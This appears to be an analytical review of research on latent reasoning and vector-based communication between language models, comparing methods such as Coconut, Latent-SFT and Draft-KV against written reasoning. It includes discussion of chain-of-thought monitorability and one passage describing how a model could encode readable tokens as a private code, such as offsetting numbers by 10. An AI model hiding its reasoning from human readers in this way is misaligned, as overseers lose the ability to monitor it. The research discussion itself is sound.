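Suppose a text describes a coin hidden under one of three cups, giving its starting position and a list of ten swaps of the cups. Suppose also that a model with six layers can follow one swap per layer. At the end of the text, layer 1 computes where the coin is after the first swap, layer 2 after the second, and so on. After layer 6, the model has followed six of the ten swaps and has no layers left.

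If the model writes "left after six", those words enter at layer 1, and the model can follow the last four swaps in its next pass. The note only has to distinguish 3 × 10 = 30 combinations of place and progress, which takes 4.9 bits and would fit into one token. As with the table-lookup puzzles, a vector would be much better than a token only if the model had to pass on many such results at once.

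*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes the same problem for any model that tracks a changing situation, if each update depends on the previous one.

Some problems allow a shortcut. The model could combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while it combines swaps 3 and 4, and then keep combining the results in pairs, which would take four rounds for ten swaps. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that for certain problems of this kind, the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's length. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

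The bottleneck can cause mistakes long before a model runs out of layers. In one example, a man takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash's first answer recommended footwear for a river bank, but its next answer was that the bank very likely had a cash machine. An earlier study of Gemma 2 9B may explain why. The lower layers left "bank" ambiguous, and only the deeper layers identified it as a river bank, so the lower layers at later positions couldn't use that information. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

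*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a reasoning model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. The analogy leaves out that, in each new pass, every layer of the model can also read the intermediate results it computed at earlier positions.

### What sampling discards

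Suppose a model working on a maths problem gives "add" a probability of 50%, "multiply" 40% and "divide" 10%, and the software draws "multiply". The token doesn't show that "add" was more likely or that the choice was close. It also leaves out intermediate results that the model has computed but not written out, such as a rough value for the product.

Later passes can still read some of this from the cache. The top layer computes its keys and values from the vector that enters it, so the cache lacks only what the top layer adds. If a layer halfway up had already compared "add" with "multiply", the layers above it can read traces of that comparison at later positions, but the lower layers can't and would have to repeat it.

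### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut to avoid this loss. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes Coconut and its successor CODI with the same two equations:

hₜ = F(question, e₁, …, eₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

F is the transformer, hₜ is its final hidden state at the last position, and eₜ₊₁ is the next input. In Coconut, g passes hₜ on unchanged. In CODI, g is a small trained network that adapts hₜ. After a fixed number of latent steps, often six, the model goes back to writing tokens and gives its answer.

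Coconut starts with a model trained on written solutions, then replaces the written steps with latent ones in stages until no written steps remain. CODI instead trains a written and a latent reasoner at the same time and makes their hidden states more similar at one key token.

Hao and colleagues claimed that one vector can hold several possible next steps. They tested this on ProsQA, a set of made-up logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists rules such as "every A is a B" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. Many chains of rules lead nowhere, and a written solution has to pick one chain to follow. A vector could instead hold every category within one step of the start, then every category within two steps, and so on, which is breadth-first search. Later theoretical work showed that models that reason in vectors can in principle solve such problems far more efficiently than models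 that reason in written tokens.

With GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On grade-school maths, Coconut scored 34.1%, below written reasoning at 42.9% but above a model that answered without reasoning, at 16.5%.

### Comparisons with written reasoning

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, blame Coconut's weak maths results on the kind of vector it feeds back. They found that final hidden states look statistically very different from the token embeddings that the first layer was trained on. Their method, Latent-SFT, feeds back a mixture of token embeddings instead:

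z = Σ αᵥ eᵥ, summed over the vocabulary

Here eᵥ is the embedding of token *v*, and αᵥ is the probability the model gives it. The mixture keeps the alternatives and their probabilities, which sampling would discard, and is closer to the token embeddings that the first layer normally receives. During training, each mixture has to summarise a short stretch of a written solution well enough for the model to continue from it.

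Earlier methods such as Soft Thinking fed back mixtures of token embeddings without any additional training. According to Deng and colleagues, these methods brought only marginal gains and didn't shorten the reasoning, because they mostly behaved as if they always picked the most likely token. That fits the low entropy of reasoning text, since a mixture in which one token has a probability of 0.99 is almost exactly that token's embedding.

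Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A\*-Thought-V2*, replace only part of the text. They represent each step of a solution as a point in a simplified space and check whether it moves towards the answer. Steps that do so stay in writing. The others, which are mostly checks, corrections and explorations, become one vector each. The table compares these methods with written reasoning:

| Method | Model | Test | Written reasoning (%) | With vectors (%) |
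|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | GPT-2 Small | grade-school maths | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| CODI | GPT-2 Small | grade-school maths | 42.9 | 43.7 |
| Latent-SFT | Llama 3.2 1B | four simple maths tests | 53.8 | 55.8 |
| Latent-SFT | Llama 3.2 3B | four simple maths tests | 62.2 | 62.7 |
| Latent-SFT | Qwen 7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 73.8 | 79.8 |
| Latent-SFT | Qwen 7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
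| A\*-Thought-V2 | Qwen3.5-9B | six maths and science tests | 89.0 | 91.5 |
| A\*-Thought-V2 | Qwen3.6-27B | six maths and science tests | 92.9 | 93.9 |

Latent-SFT also needed far fewer steps. The 1B model took about 10 latent steps per problem instead of 57 written tokens.

But the comparison wasn't quite even. Latent-SFT starts from the model trained on written solutions and trains it further. It also adds random noise to its training targets, which helps the model generalise. Without the noise, the 1B model scored 53.2%, slightly below written reasoning. With the 7B model, Deng and colleagues limited all reasoning to about 4,000 tokens. On AIME the written solutions averaged 4,016 tokens, so most of them probably reached the limit.

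A\*-Thought-V2 makes a fairer comparison, because it trained both the text and vector versions on the same set of about 3,000 solutions. The vector version also used about 16% fewer tokens. For the 27B model, however, four-fifths of the average gain came from a single test, MATH-500, where the score rose from 91.9% to 96.7%. SwiReasoning, a method that switches between text and vectors without extra training, reached 97.8% on that test but scored slightly below written reasoning on average. The text-only model may have lost points on MATH-500 for a simple reason such as rambling. Its solutions there were more than twice as long as those of either other method.

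A\*-Thought-V2 gives the model different kinds of vectors in training and in use. In training, the vector for a step is the average of its tokens' embeddings, which ignores word order. When the model solves new problems, it gets its own final hidden state instead, the kind of vector that Deng and colleagues found so different from embeddings. If the model works well despite this switch, it may not depend much on the vectors' exact contents. But deleting the same kind of steps did far worse, averaging 80.4% for the 27B model, so either the vectors or the extra passes help, or deletion disrupts the training text.

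Comparisons between latent methods are even less reliable. CODI scored 13.3% on grade-school maths when Deng and colleagues tested it with the 1B model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe got 42.2% on the same test with the published CODI version of GPT-2, a much smaller model (*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, 2026).

Latent reasoning is also hard to train with reinforcement learning, which now produces much of the progress in written reasoning. The usual method samples several solutions to a problem and makes the tokens in the better ones more likely. A latent step has no token whose probability the method could raise. *The Weight of Silence* cites two groups that tried reinforcement learning, one on a looped model and one on a Coconut-style model, and neither found a significant improvement.

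### Do models use the latent steps?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the GPT-2 models' latent reasoning short by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker after zero to five steps, then checked whether the answer matched the one after all six.

On the logic puzzles, both Coconut and CODI usually gave the same answer without any latent steps. Coconut therefore doesn't need to search in its latent steps to reach its high score on ProsQA. It may search within a single forward pass or not search at all. A GPT-2 trained to answer directly scored only 76%, so Coconut's advantage probably comes from its training, which includes written solutions.

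On grade-school maths, the models did use their latent steps, but they typically reached their final answer after half to two-thirds of them. The model that reasoned in text needed nearly all of its written solution to reach its answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then looked at what the maths models' vectors contained. They multiplied each vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the model were about to write a token, and listed the ten most likely tokens. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order in Coconut's latent steps, as in a written solution.

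When the model answered correctly, the researchers could find a complete standard solution this way in 93% of cases for Coconut and 71% for CODI. These figures count numbers from the question as already available. When the researchers searched for the solutions to five unrelated problems instead, they found at least one in only 7% of cases for Coconut and 2% for CODI. They found the standard solution less often when it was longer. For Coconut, the rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones.

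In simple arithmetic, the latent steps seem to hold mostly what the model would otherwise have written. Intermediate results like 30 and 40 fit easily into tokens. But the method can only find solutions that the researchers already know, so it could miss other content in the same vectors.

Deng and colleagues found signs of parallel reasoning in Latent-SFT. They wrote several alternative solutions to each maths problem, measured how strongly each mixture supported the different solutions, and found that the support was spread over three to four of them on average. Solutions to the same problem often share numbers, which may explain some of this spread. Even if the model follows four solutions at once, the next number in each would fit in four tokens, which is far less than a thousand times what one token can hold.

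*The Weight of Silence* tested the contents of the vectors more directly. Its author, Ishan Kshirsagar, trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves with latent reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, although the moves were no closer to those of a strong chess engine. A version that reasoned in words reached 52%, but it hadn't had the extra stage of latent training.

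Kshirsagar then interfered with the latent steps:

| Change to the latent steps | Effect on legal moves |
|---|---|
| The same fixed vector for every board | none detected |
| Random noise of matching size | none detected |
| Steps removed | small loss |
| Vectors set to exactly zero | collapse, to 9% |

A vector that is the same for every board carries zero bits about the board. The model played just as well with such a vector, so it made no measurable use of the thousands of bits its own vectors could hold. The collapse with all-zero vectors doesn't contradict this, because they are unlike anything the model was trained on, and that alone can disrupt it. Kshirsagar concludes that latent training mainly improved the model's weights. The small loss from removing the steps suggests that the extra positions helped slightly, whatever they contained.

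*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports similar results for two models that answer questions about images, Monet and Mirage. Replacing all of Mirage's latent vectors with noise made almost no difference. As in chess, the one large drop came from using vectors close to zero, which made the model repeat itself.

Other researchers disagree. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on maths and general questions, and concluded that latent vectors carry meaningful reasoning that researchers can steer. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trained models on small logical problems using only the final answers. The models learned to attend mainly to the latest latent vector, which summarized the work so far. It is unclear whether one vector could do this for a long proof.

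These results may be compatible. Latent steps are useful to a model when it can't finish the problem in one forward pass, and the logic puzzles evidently didn't require more than one. A fair test of the vectors' extra capacity would need problems with more intermediate results than a few tokens can hold.

### Do vectors accumulate errors that tokens remove?

One argument for feeding back tokens is that it keeps noise from building up, as digital relays do in telephone networks. An analogue relay passes on noise along with the signal, so the noise grows with every relay. A digital relay matches the signal to a symbol and sends out a clean copy of that symbol. Similarly, when a model samples a token, the next pass starts from an exact embedding, however imprecise the final hidden state was.

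Suppose a model has to store a number that is a multiple of 0.1 between 0 and 1, and each step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the combined error has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.32, and the number is unreadable. If the model rounds to the nearest permitted value at each step, the stored number becomes wrong only when a single error exceeds 0.05. The chance of at least one such error in 1,000 steps is about 0.06%.

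Tokens also make the remaining errors easier to find. A wrong word is a specific choice, so the model can reread it, write "wait" and try another. When a vector is slightly off in thousands of dimensions, there is no single choice to revise.

One objection is that a forward pass already carries continuous vectors from layer to layer without rounding them to words. Defenders of the argument reply that this chain is short. In a 60-layer model that reasons in text, no hidden state is more than 60 layers away from exact tokens. If the model instead feeds back vectors for 100 steps, that distance can reach 6,000 layers.

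But errors don't have to accumulate. If each step in the example also shrank the existing error by 10%, the error's standard deviation would level off at about 0.023, well below the spacing of the values. A network can learn to shrink errors by pulling its state towards certain preferred values. These would be something like a vocabulary of its own, which might suit reasoning better than English does. Tokens can also introduce errors, for instance when they split a number into awkward pieces, and a wrong token stays in the text for every later step to read.

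In Deng and colleagues' tests on AIME, Latent-SFT took nearly 1,500 latent steps per problem and still slightly outscored written reasoning, so a long chain of vectors doesn't inevitably break down. Those vectors were mixtures of token embeddings, though. When the researchers used unrestricted hidden states instead, the AIME score fell from 19.2% to 7.8%. On the easier MATH-500, with chains half as long, the score fell proportionally less, from 79.8% to 67.8%. Unrestricted vectors may drift more, but harder problems and unfamiliar inputs could produce the same pattern.

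### Passing several tokens per step

A model could also pass more information to its next step by turning each final vector into several tokens. *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese*, an online forum post, proposes that a small decoder write a phrase, or even a sentence, for each vector, and that an encoder turn this text into the next input. Six tokens could carry 100 bits without six passes through the full model, and people could still read them.

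A commenter worried that the groups of tokens might turn into a private language. The post's author replied that this would be a danger if the model sampled the tokens in a group independently, but that the decoder would write them in order, like any language model.

Other commenters doubted that written reasoning is limited by how much information each token can carry. They argued that reinforcement learning should reward a model for putting more information into each token if that helped, yet the reasoning they had seen was repetitive and full of stock phrases. The measurements of less than one bit per token in small reasoning models support this view. Some models also do better after producing meaningless filler tokens, which give them extra computation but no new information. Denser reasoning might still help, since a model could gain from both more steps and more information per step.

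Even when a model reasons in readable tokens, a person may not be able to follow its reasoning, because the model could also use the tokens as a code, as Levy and colleagues point out. For example, when calculating a series of numbers, it could write each one with 10 added and subtract the 10 when reading it back. The numbers would look wrong to a human reader, but the model could still use them.

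### Looped layers and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth". Such a model, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. Only part of Astra reportedly works this way, and OpenAI says it limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning readable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

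*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) calls looping vertical reasoning, because it takes place within the model's hidden states at one position. Coconut's reasoning is horizontal, because each vector becomes the input at a new position. In a looped model, results from upper layers can return to lower ones without passing through a token, but only until the loops end. If the six-layer model in the cup example ran its layers twice, it could follow twelve swaps before it had to write anything down. Mozer and colleagues make the general point that looping raises the limit on depth without removing it.

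OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) takes this to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Several safety researchers were alarmed anyway, mainly because other companies might follow and go further.

Astra's written reasoning is shorter than that of earlier models, but Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping is the cause. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write less. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) supports this doubt. It varied the number of loops in Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance, and found that the length of the written reasoning stayed about the same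 on most tasks.

Looping and writing may even work better together. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found that a coding model gained more from combining them than the sum of its gains from each alone. A single extra loop worked best. The paper suggests that writing breaks the problem into steps while looping improves the model's work on each step.

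## Does a second model use the contents of a hidden state sent to it?

A model can read facts and answers from a latent message when it doesn't already have them. On standard test questions, which the receiver is also given, a message made for a different question usually works about as well as the right one. Several systems that send vectors raise accuracy, but in many tests most of the gain comes from something other than the message's contents.

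### How one model reads another's cache

Two copies of the same model can use each other's keys and values directly. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) builds on this with LatentMAS, which links several copies without any training. In the sequential version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judger work on a question in turn. Each of the first three reads its instructions and then takes, for example, 40 latent steps, feeding its final hidden state back in as Coconut does. The software places the resulting cache in front of the next agent's own cache, so that agent's attention can look up the entries as if it had processed those positions itself.

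*KVComm* (2025) sends the cache from only some layers, chosen by how much attention they receive on sample tasks and by a built-in preference for certain depths. The paper reports that the method's accuracy is comparable to or better than that of other methods, while it sends as little as a third as much data.

Two different models can't swap caches this way, because they may have different numbers of layers and heads, and they represent the same content with different vectors. *Cache-to-Cache* (C2C, 2025) trains a projector, a network that converts the sender's keys and values and merges them with the receiver's. Both models process the same input, and their weights stay fixed.

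In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call their version dense latent communication. Their projector removes the rotation that encodes position in the sender's keys, transforms the content, and then applies the receiver's rotation. It first learns to reproduce the cache the receiver would have computed from the same text, then learns to help the receiver answer correctly, whether or not the receiver also has that text.

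### The reported gains over text

All of these systems did well in their developers' own tests. LatentMAS beat agents that wrote to each other in text by an average of 2.8 to 4.6 points, and the lower figure was for the sequential chain. C2C also reports consistently higher accuracy than communication through text.

Chen and colleagues tested six pairings of Qwen3 models. When both models could see the question, dense latent communication beat text on all three tests whose training questions were used to train it. When only the sender could see the question, it beat both text and C2C in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) split the evidence for each question between two models. Its trained translator averaged 52.4, compared with 48.9 for text.

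These figures compare complete systems, so they don't show why the systems with vectors did better. The receiver may have used the contents of the vectors, but it may also have benefited from the projector's training or from having extra positions to attend to.

### Swapping in the wrong message

Researchers can separate these explanations by giving the receiver a message that the sender made for a different question. Everything else stays the same, and the wrong message is just as well formed as the right one. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, define two quantities:

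system gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with no message

pairing gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with a wrong message

Suppose a receiver scores 40% with no message, 55% with the right message and 54% with a wrong one. The system gain (55% versus 40%) is 15 points, but the pairing gain (55% versus 54%) is only 1 point, so the receiver would have done nearly as well if the sender had never seen the question.

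Real systems came close to this. Wu and colleagues tested C2C with a 0.5-billion-parameter sender and a 0.6-billion-parameter receiver, and LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B:

| System | Test | System gain (points) | Pairing gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2C | MMLU-Redux (a revised MMLU) | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| C2C | OpenBookQA (science) | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| C2C | ARC-Challenge (science) | 15.44 | 0.42 |
| LatentMAS | ARC-Challenge (science) | 4.86 | 0.60 |

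C2C's gain seems to come mostly from its trained projector. When the researchers averaged the projector's output over messages for five other questions, the receiver kept 93% to 96% of its accuracy. As the sender grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the receiver fixed, the sender's own accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose by almost 30 points, but the receiver's rose by only 3.5.

The pairing gain wasn't near zero in every version of C2C. Wu and colleagues also trained projectors for other pairs of models, and there it reached almost 7 points. That case shows why the pairing gain needs to be read together with the system gain. On ARC-Easy, the receiver scored 57.4% with the right message and 50.6% with a wrong one, but 63.5% with no message at all. The two gains are related by

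pairing gain = system gain + (accuracy alone − accuracy with a wrong message)

Here that is 6.8 = −6.1 + 12.9. The pairing gain was positive only because wrong messages did even more harm than right ones.

Wu and colleagues couldn't run this test on dense latent communication, because no implementation was available.

### Sending facts that the receiver lacks

A pairing gain near zero could mean that the message's contents never reach the receiver, or that the receiver doesn't need them. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tests which is true. The sender reads four made-up facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". Apart from the message, the receiver sees only a question that names one of the signal words and asks which of four names goes with it. The names and words are fresh random strings, so the receiver can't know the answer without the message.

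These are the results for LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B, over three runs of 500 questions:

| What the receiver got | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Cache containing the right facts | 100 |
| The right facts as text | 100 |
| Cache containing facts irrelevant to the question | 23–25 |
| Cache made for another question | 11–12 |
| Cache with every number set to zero | about 2 |

Random guessing would score 25%. Scores can fall below that because answers in the wrong format count as errors, and because a wrong cache can lead the receiver to a wrong answer. When the cache was made for another question, about 64% of the receiver's answers were the correct option for that question, so the receiver was clearly using the cache's contents.

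Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and phi-4 also scored above 99% with the right cache. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored only 84% to 86%, although it got almost every question right when it received the facts as text.

The other two systems did much worse. Cheng and colleagues adapted KVComm to Qwen3-8B, where it sent the cache from 11 of 36 layers. The receiver scored 31% to 33% with the right message and 22% to 23% with a wrong one. The gain from the right message is real, but only about a tenth of the gain LatentMAS achieved with the full cache. With C2C, the receiver scored about 23% whether the message was right or wrong. In both setups, the receiver scored above 99% when it got the facts as text.

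The result for C2C is weak evidence about how it performs in normal use. Its projector learned to combine two models' representations of the same text, not to transfer facts that were in only one model's input. The C2C paper also gives no detailed results for the pair of models used in this test.

So a cache can deliver private facts perfectly, but in this test it beat text only with Qwen3-4B, and only by one point (99.7% compared with 98.7%). The receiver may even have got the facts in a form close to text, because LatentMAS sends the cache entries for the words the sender read as well as those for its latent steps. When Cheng and colleagues used a version that keeps only the newest latent steps, accuracy fell to about 3.5% with either the right or a wrong cache. This fits a simple explanation, that the receiver looks up the facts at the positions of the original words. It doesn't prove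 that the latent steps lacked the facts, because most of the answers in that version were unreadable.

### Questions that the receiver can see

Cheng and colleagues then used ordinary tests: GSM8K (grade-school maths), ARC-Challenge and MedQA (a medical licensing exam). Here the receiver gets the full question, so the sender knows nothing that the receiver couldn't work out for itself. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with 500 questions per test and five runs:

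| Model and test | No cache | Zeroed cache | Another question's cache | Right cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.4 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.6 | 95.8 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.2 | 60.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 |

The right cache and the wrong one gave almost the same accuracy. Before looking at the results, Cheng and colleagues decided to call two scores equivalent if they could rule out a difference of 2.8 points, the average gain over text that LatentMAS reports for its sequential chain. The scores were equivalent by this standard in all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and test, including two with Qwen3-14B. Mistral-Nemo-12B also showed no gain from the right cache, but its results varied too much to establish equivalence.

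Equivalence within 2.8 points allows for a small effect, and Qwen3-4B did score 1.5 points higher on GSM8K with a cache from the right question than with one from a wrong question. But it scored higher still with no cache, and on ARC-Challenge the cache lowered its score by 7 points whichever question it came from.

On MedQA, comparing the original cache with a zeroed one overstates how much the receiver used the contents. Setting the cache to zero lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but substituting a cache made for another question lowered it by only 0.4. Of the 14.7 points, 3.7 came from damage done by the zeroed cache, since the receiver did better with no cache. Another 10.6 were the benefit of having any well-formed cache, and 0.4 the benefit of having the one for the right question.

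Part of that 10.6 came from answer format. The scoring software couldn't read 554 of the 2,500 answers when the receiver had no cache, compared with 34 when it had the right cache. Among readable answers, accuracy was about 82% without a cache and 76% with the right one. The unreadable answers may have been to harder questions, so this doesn't show that the cache made the model worse at medicine. But the right cache could have produced its whole 11-point gain by helping the model finish with a readable answer.

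The receiver's accuracy depended on the cache's contents in these tests. It fell to almost zero when the researchers filled the cache with random numbers of the same average size and spread.

One objection is that Qwen3-8B already answered more than 90% of the questions correctly on two of the three tests, which left little for a message to improve. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran a similar audit of LatentMAS a month earlier and included MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They split the effect of a message into the part that a wrong message also has and the pairing gain:

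| Model and test | Questions | Total effect (points) | Effect of a wrong message | Pairing gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

The 6.7-point pairing gain for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 is the best sign that a receiver can benefit from the contents of a message even when it can see the question. The estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 12.5. For Qwen3-8B, the intervals for the pairing gain include zero on both tests.

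The two audits report different numbers for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K but show the same pattern. Compared with the model working alone, a wrong message lowered accuracy by 3 points in one audit and 6 in the other, while the right message lowered it only slightly in both. Some of the pairing gain may therefore arise because a cache about the same problem disrupts the receiver less than a cache about another problem.

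Zhang and Emu also tested whether the message had to come from a separate agent by having the receiver produce a latent message for itself with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did about as well with its own message as with the sender's. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B did 10 points better with the sender's message, but that is a difference of only four questions out of 40.

The LatentMAS paper has its own evidence that the cache matters. When agents kept their latent steps but passed on text instead of caches, accuracy fell. However, according to Cheng and colleagues, the software cut that text to its last 128 tokens. Accuracy on GSM8K was 85.5% with the shortened text, compared with 92.3% for agents that both reasoned and communicated in full text. The missing text could therefore have caused the drop.

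### Sending the working instead of the question

Wu and colleagues suspected that earlier systems had small pairing gains because they sent the wrong thing. C2C sends the sender's cache for the question, but the receiver can already read the question. In Draft-KV, published in September 2026, the sender first writes a draft answer in ordinary text. The software then takes the keys and values at the draft tokens' positions from four of the sender's layers.

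Trained matrices convert these keys and values for use in four of the receiver's layers, and the receiver reads them through a separate attention step. A trained gate controls how strongly the result affects the residual stream. Both models stay frozen. For most model pairs, the trained parts have 1.05 million parameters, 348 times fewer than C2C's projector.

The receiver is frozen, so training changes only the matrices and gates. It has three stages: reproducing a text from the sender's vectors, answering general requests with the help of the sender's draft, and answering science questions from ARC. The last stage includes a penalty if a wrong message makes the receiver perform much worse than it would with no message, to keep it from relying on messages regardless of their content.

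The result was a large pairing gain. With Qwen3-8B as the sender and a receiver of only 0.5 billion parameters, accuracy on MMLU-Redux was:

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.45 |
| Receiver with a wrong latent message | 36.40 |
| Receiver with the sender's draft as text | 72.05 |
| Sender alone | 75.04 |
| Receiver with the right latent message | 78.04 |

Wu and colleagues tested seven pairs of models on five multiple-choice tests. The pairing gain was positive in all 35 settings and averaged 25.7 points. Stronger senders now produced much larger system gains. With the 0.5B receiver, the average system gain rose from 9.6 points with a 0.6B sender to 42.3 points with an 8B sender.

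To check that the draft made the difference, the researchers retrained the system to send the vectors for the question instead. With a 1.7B sender, the score on ARC-Challenge fell from 83.5% to 49.8%, and the pairing gain from 45.9 points to 0.2. This supports their explanation for the weak results of earlier systems, which is that a receiver gains little from another model's reading of a question it already has but can gain much more from that model's work on the answer.

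### Is the comparison with text fair?

Draft-KV beat the same draft sent as text in 33 of the 35 settings, by an average of 5.85 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that the draft's vectors preserve information that its text doesn't fully retain. The prompt and the draft determine those vectors, so the vectors add no Shannon information to the text. They could still give a small receiver more information that it can use.

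The comparison doesn't establish that either, because only the latent channel was trained. Its interface received 25,000 training updates, including thousands on multiple-choice science questions. In the text channel, a frozen 0.5B model processed the draft without any trained component.

Training can help even when the message has no useful contents. The version that sent the question's vectors raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 9.7 points over the receiver alone, and almost all of that gain remained with a wrong message. With the same models and test, Draft-KV beat text by 7.7 points. The effects of training and contents may not simply add up, but the training effect is large enough that the comparison between Draft-KV and text needs to control for it.

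The text condition was also weak by a simple standard. A receiver that just copied the sender's answer would match the sender's accuracy. With the 8B sender and the 0.5B receiver, averaging over the five tests gives these differences:

- Draft-KV was 8.1 points above text.
- Text was 6.2 points below the sender alone.
- Draft-KV was 1.9 points above the sender alone.

About three-quarters of the lead over text therefore comes from the text receiver failing to copy good answers. Scoring may explain part of the rest. The sender's answer had to be extracted from a draft of at most 512 tokens, so an unfinished draft could count as wrong, while the receiver always had to choose one of the options.

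The individual answers also support this. With a 1.7B sender on ARC-Challenge, the receiver given text changed 7.4% of the sender's correct answers to wrong ones, while the receiver using Draft-KV changed 1.1%. One of the paper's text prompts includes an instruction to treat the draft as "fallible evidence" and check it. If the evaluation used similar wording, a very weak model was encouraged to overrule a stronger one.

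A more capable receiver also narrowed the gap. When Qwen3-8B sent its drafts to Qwen3-4B, the latent interface's average lead over text was only 2.1 points, even though the interface was eight times larger for that pair. One would expect this if the smaller receiver's trouble reading text explained much of the difference.

In a second kind of test, the researchers used questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which require combining several facts, and divided the evidence between the two models. Draft-KV outscored text in all 14 settings, by 6.4 points on average, but the text messages often lowered the receiver's score. With a 0.6B sender on HotpotQA, the 0.5B receiver scored 32.3% alone, 13.2% with the text draft and 21.9% with Draft-KV's latent message.

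Draft-KV did better than either model alone in 7 of the 14 settings, which shows that the receiver can combine the message with its own evidence. But the average system gain was only 2.5 points. The pairing gain was 13.5 points, mostly because wrong messages now contained evidence about something else and hurt performance.

Draft-KV is a useful way to connect two frozen models, but the experiments don't show that vectors are a better medium than text, because they don't include a text receiver with the same amount of training on the same drafts.

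### How many of the bits does the receiver use?

In Cheng and colleagues' test with private facts, the last agent received cache entries for 544 positions, or about 640 million bits for Qwen3-8B. The correct answer was one of four options, so a perfect score shows only that the agent used at least 2 bits per question. Even the complete list of facts, eight random strings of seven letters each, contains at most 263 bits, which could fit into 16 tokens.

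The multiple-choice tests of Draft-KV have the same limit. An average message from Qwen3-8B about an MMLU-Redux question takes up about 5.9 million bits after conversion for the 0.5B receiver, but choosing among four options takes at most 2 bits. The receivers may well have used more than 2 bits to reach their answers, but these tests can't show it.

The first stage of Draft-KV's training gives a better measurement because the receiver has to reproduce a whole text of up to 128 tokens. With a 1.7B sender, the message lowered the receiver's average surprisal by about 4.3 bits per token, from about 5.4 bits without it. Each position of the message therefore supplied about 4.3 bits of what Xu and colleagues call usable information, out of the 16,384 bits it occupied.

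The token at that position would have supplied all 5.4 bits, so the vectors were a slightly worse way to pass on a text than the text itself. The vectors might also contain intermediate results that reproducing the text doesn't test, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure those in bits.

Chen and colleagues tested how much of a cache the receiver needs, using two copies of Qwen3-4B. They divided the cache into 288 groups, one for each KV head in each layer, and set some of them to zero. When the receiver could see the question, it scored 88.3% on GSM8K with only the 10 most important groups, close to the 91.7% it scored with all 288. When the question reached the receiver only through the cache, accuracy stayed low unless they kept well over half of the groups.

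The share of groups that a receiver needs therefore depends on what the receiver already has. It was about 3% in one case and more than half in the other. These are not shares of the bits, because each group could probably be stored much more compactly.

Even when a receiver needs a large part of the message, the message may not have to consist of vectors. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*, Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) gave three agents different Wikipedia articles and had them inform a fourth. The senders used the receiver's question to select relevant positions in their articles. With Qwen3-8B, 55.3% of answers over 50 tasks were correct when the senders sent a quarter of the positions, compared with 40.7% when they wrote reports.

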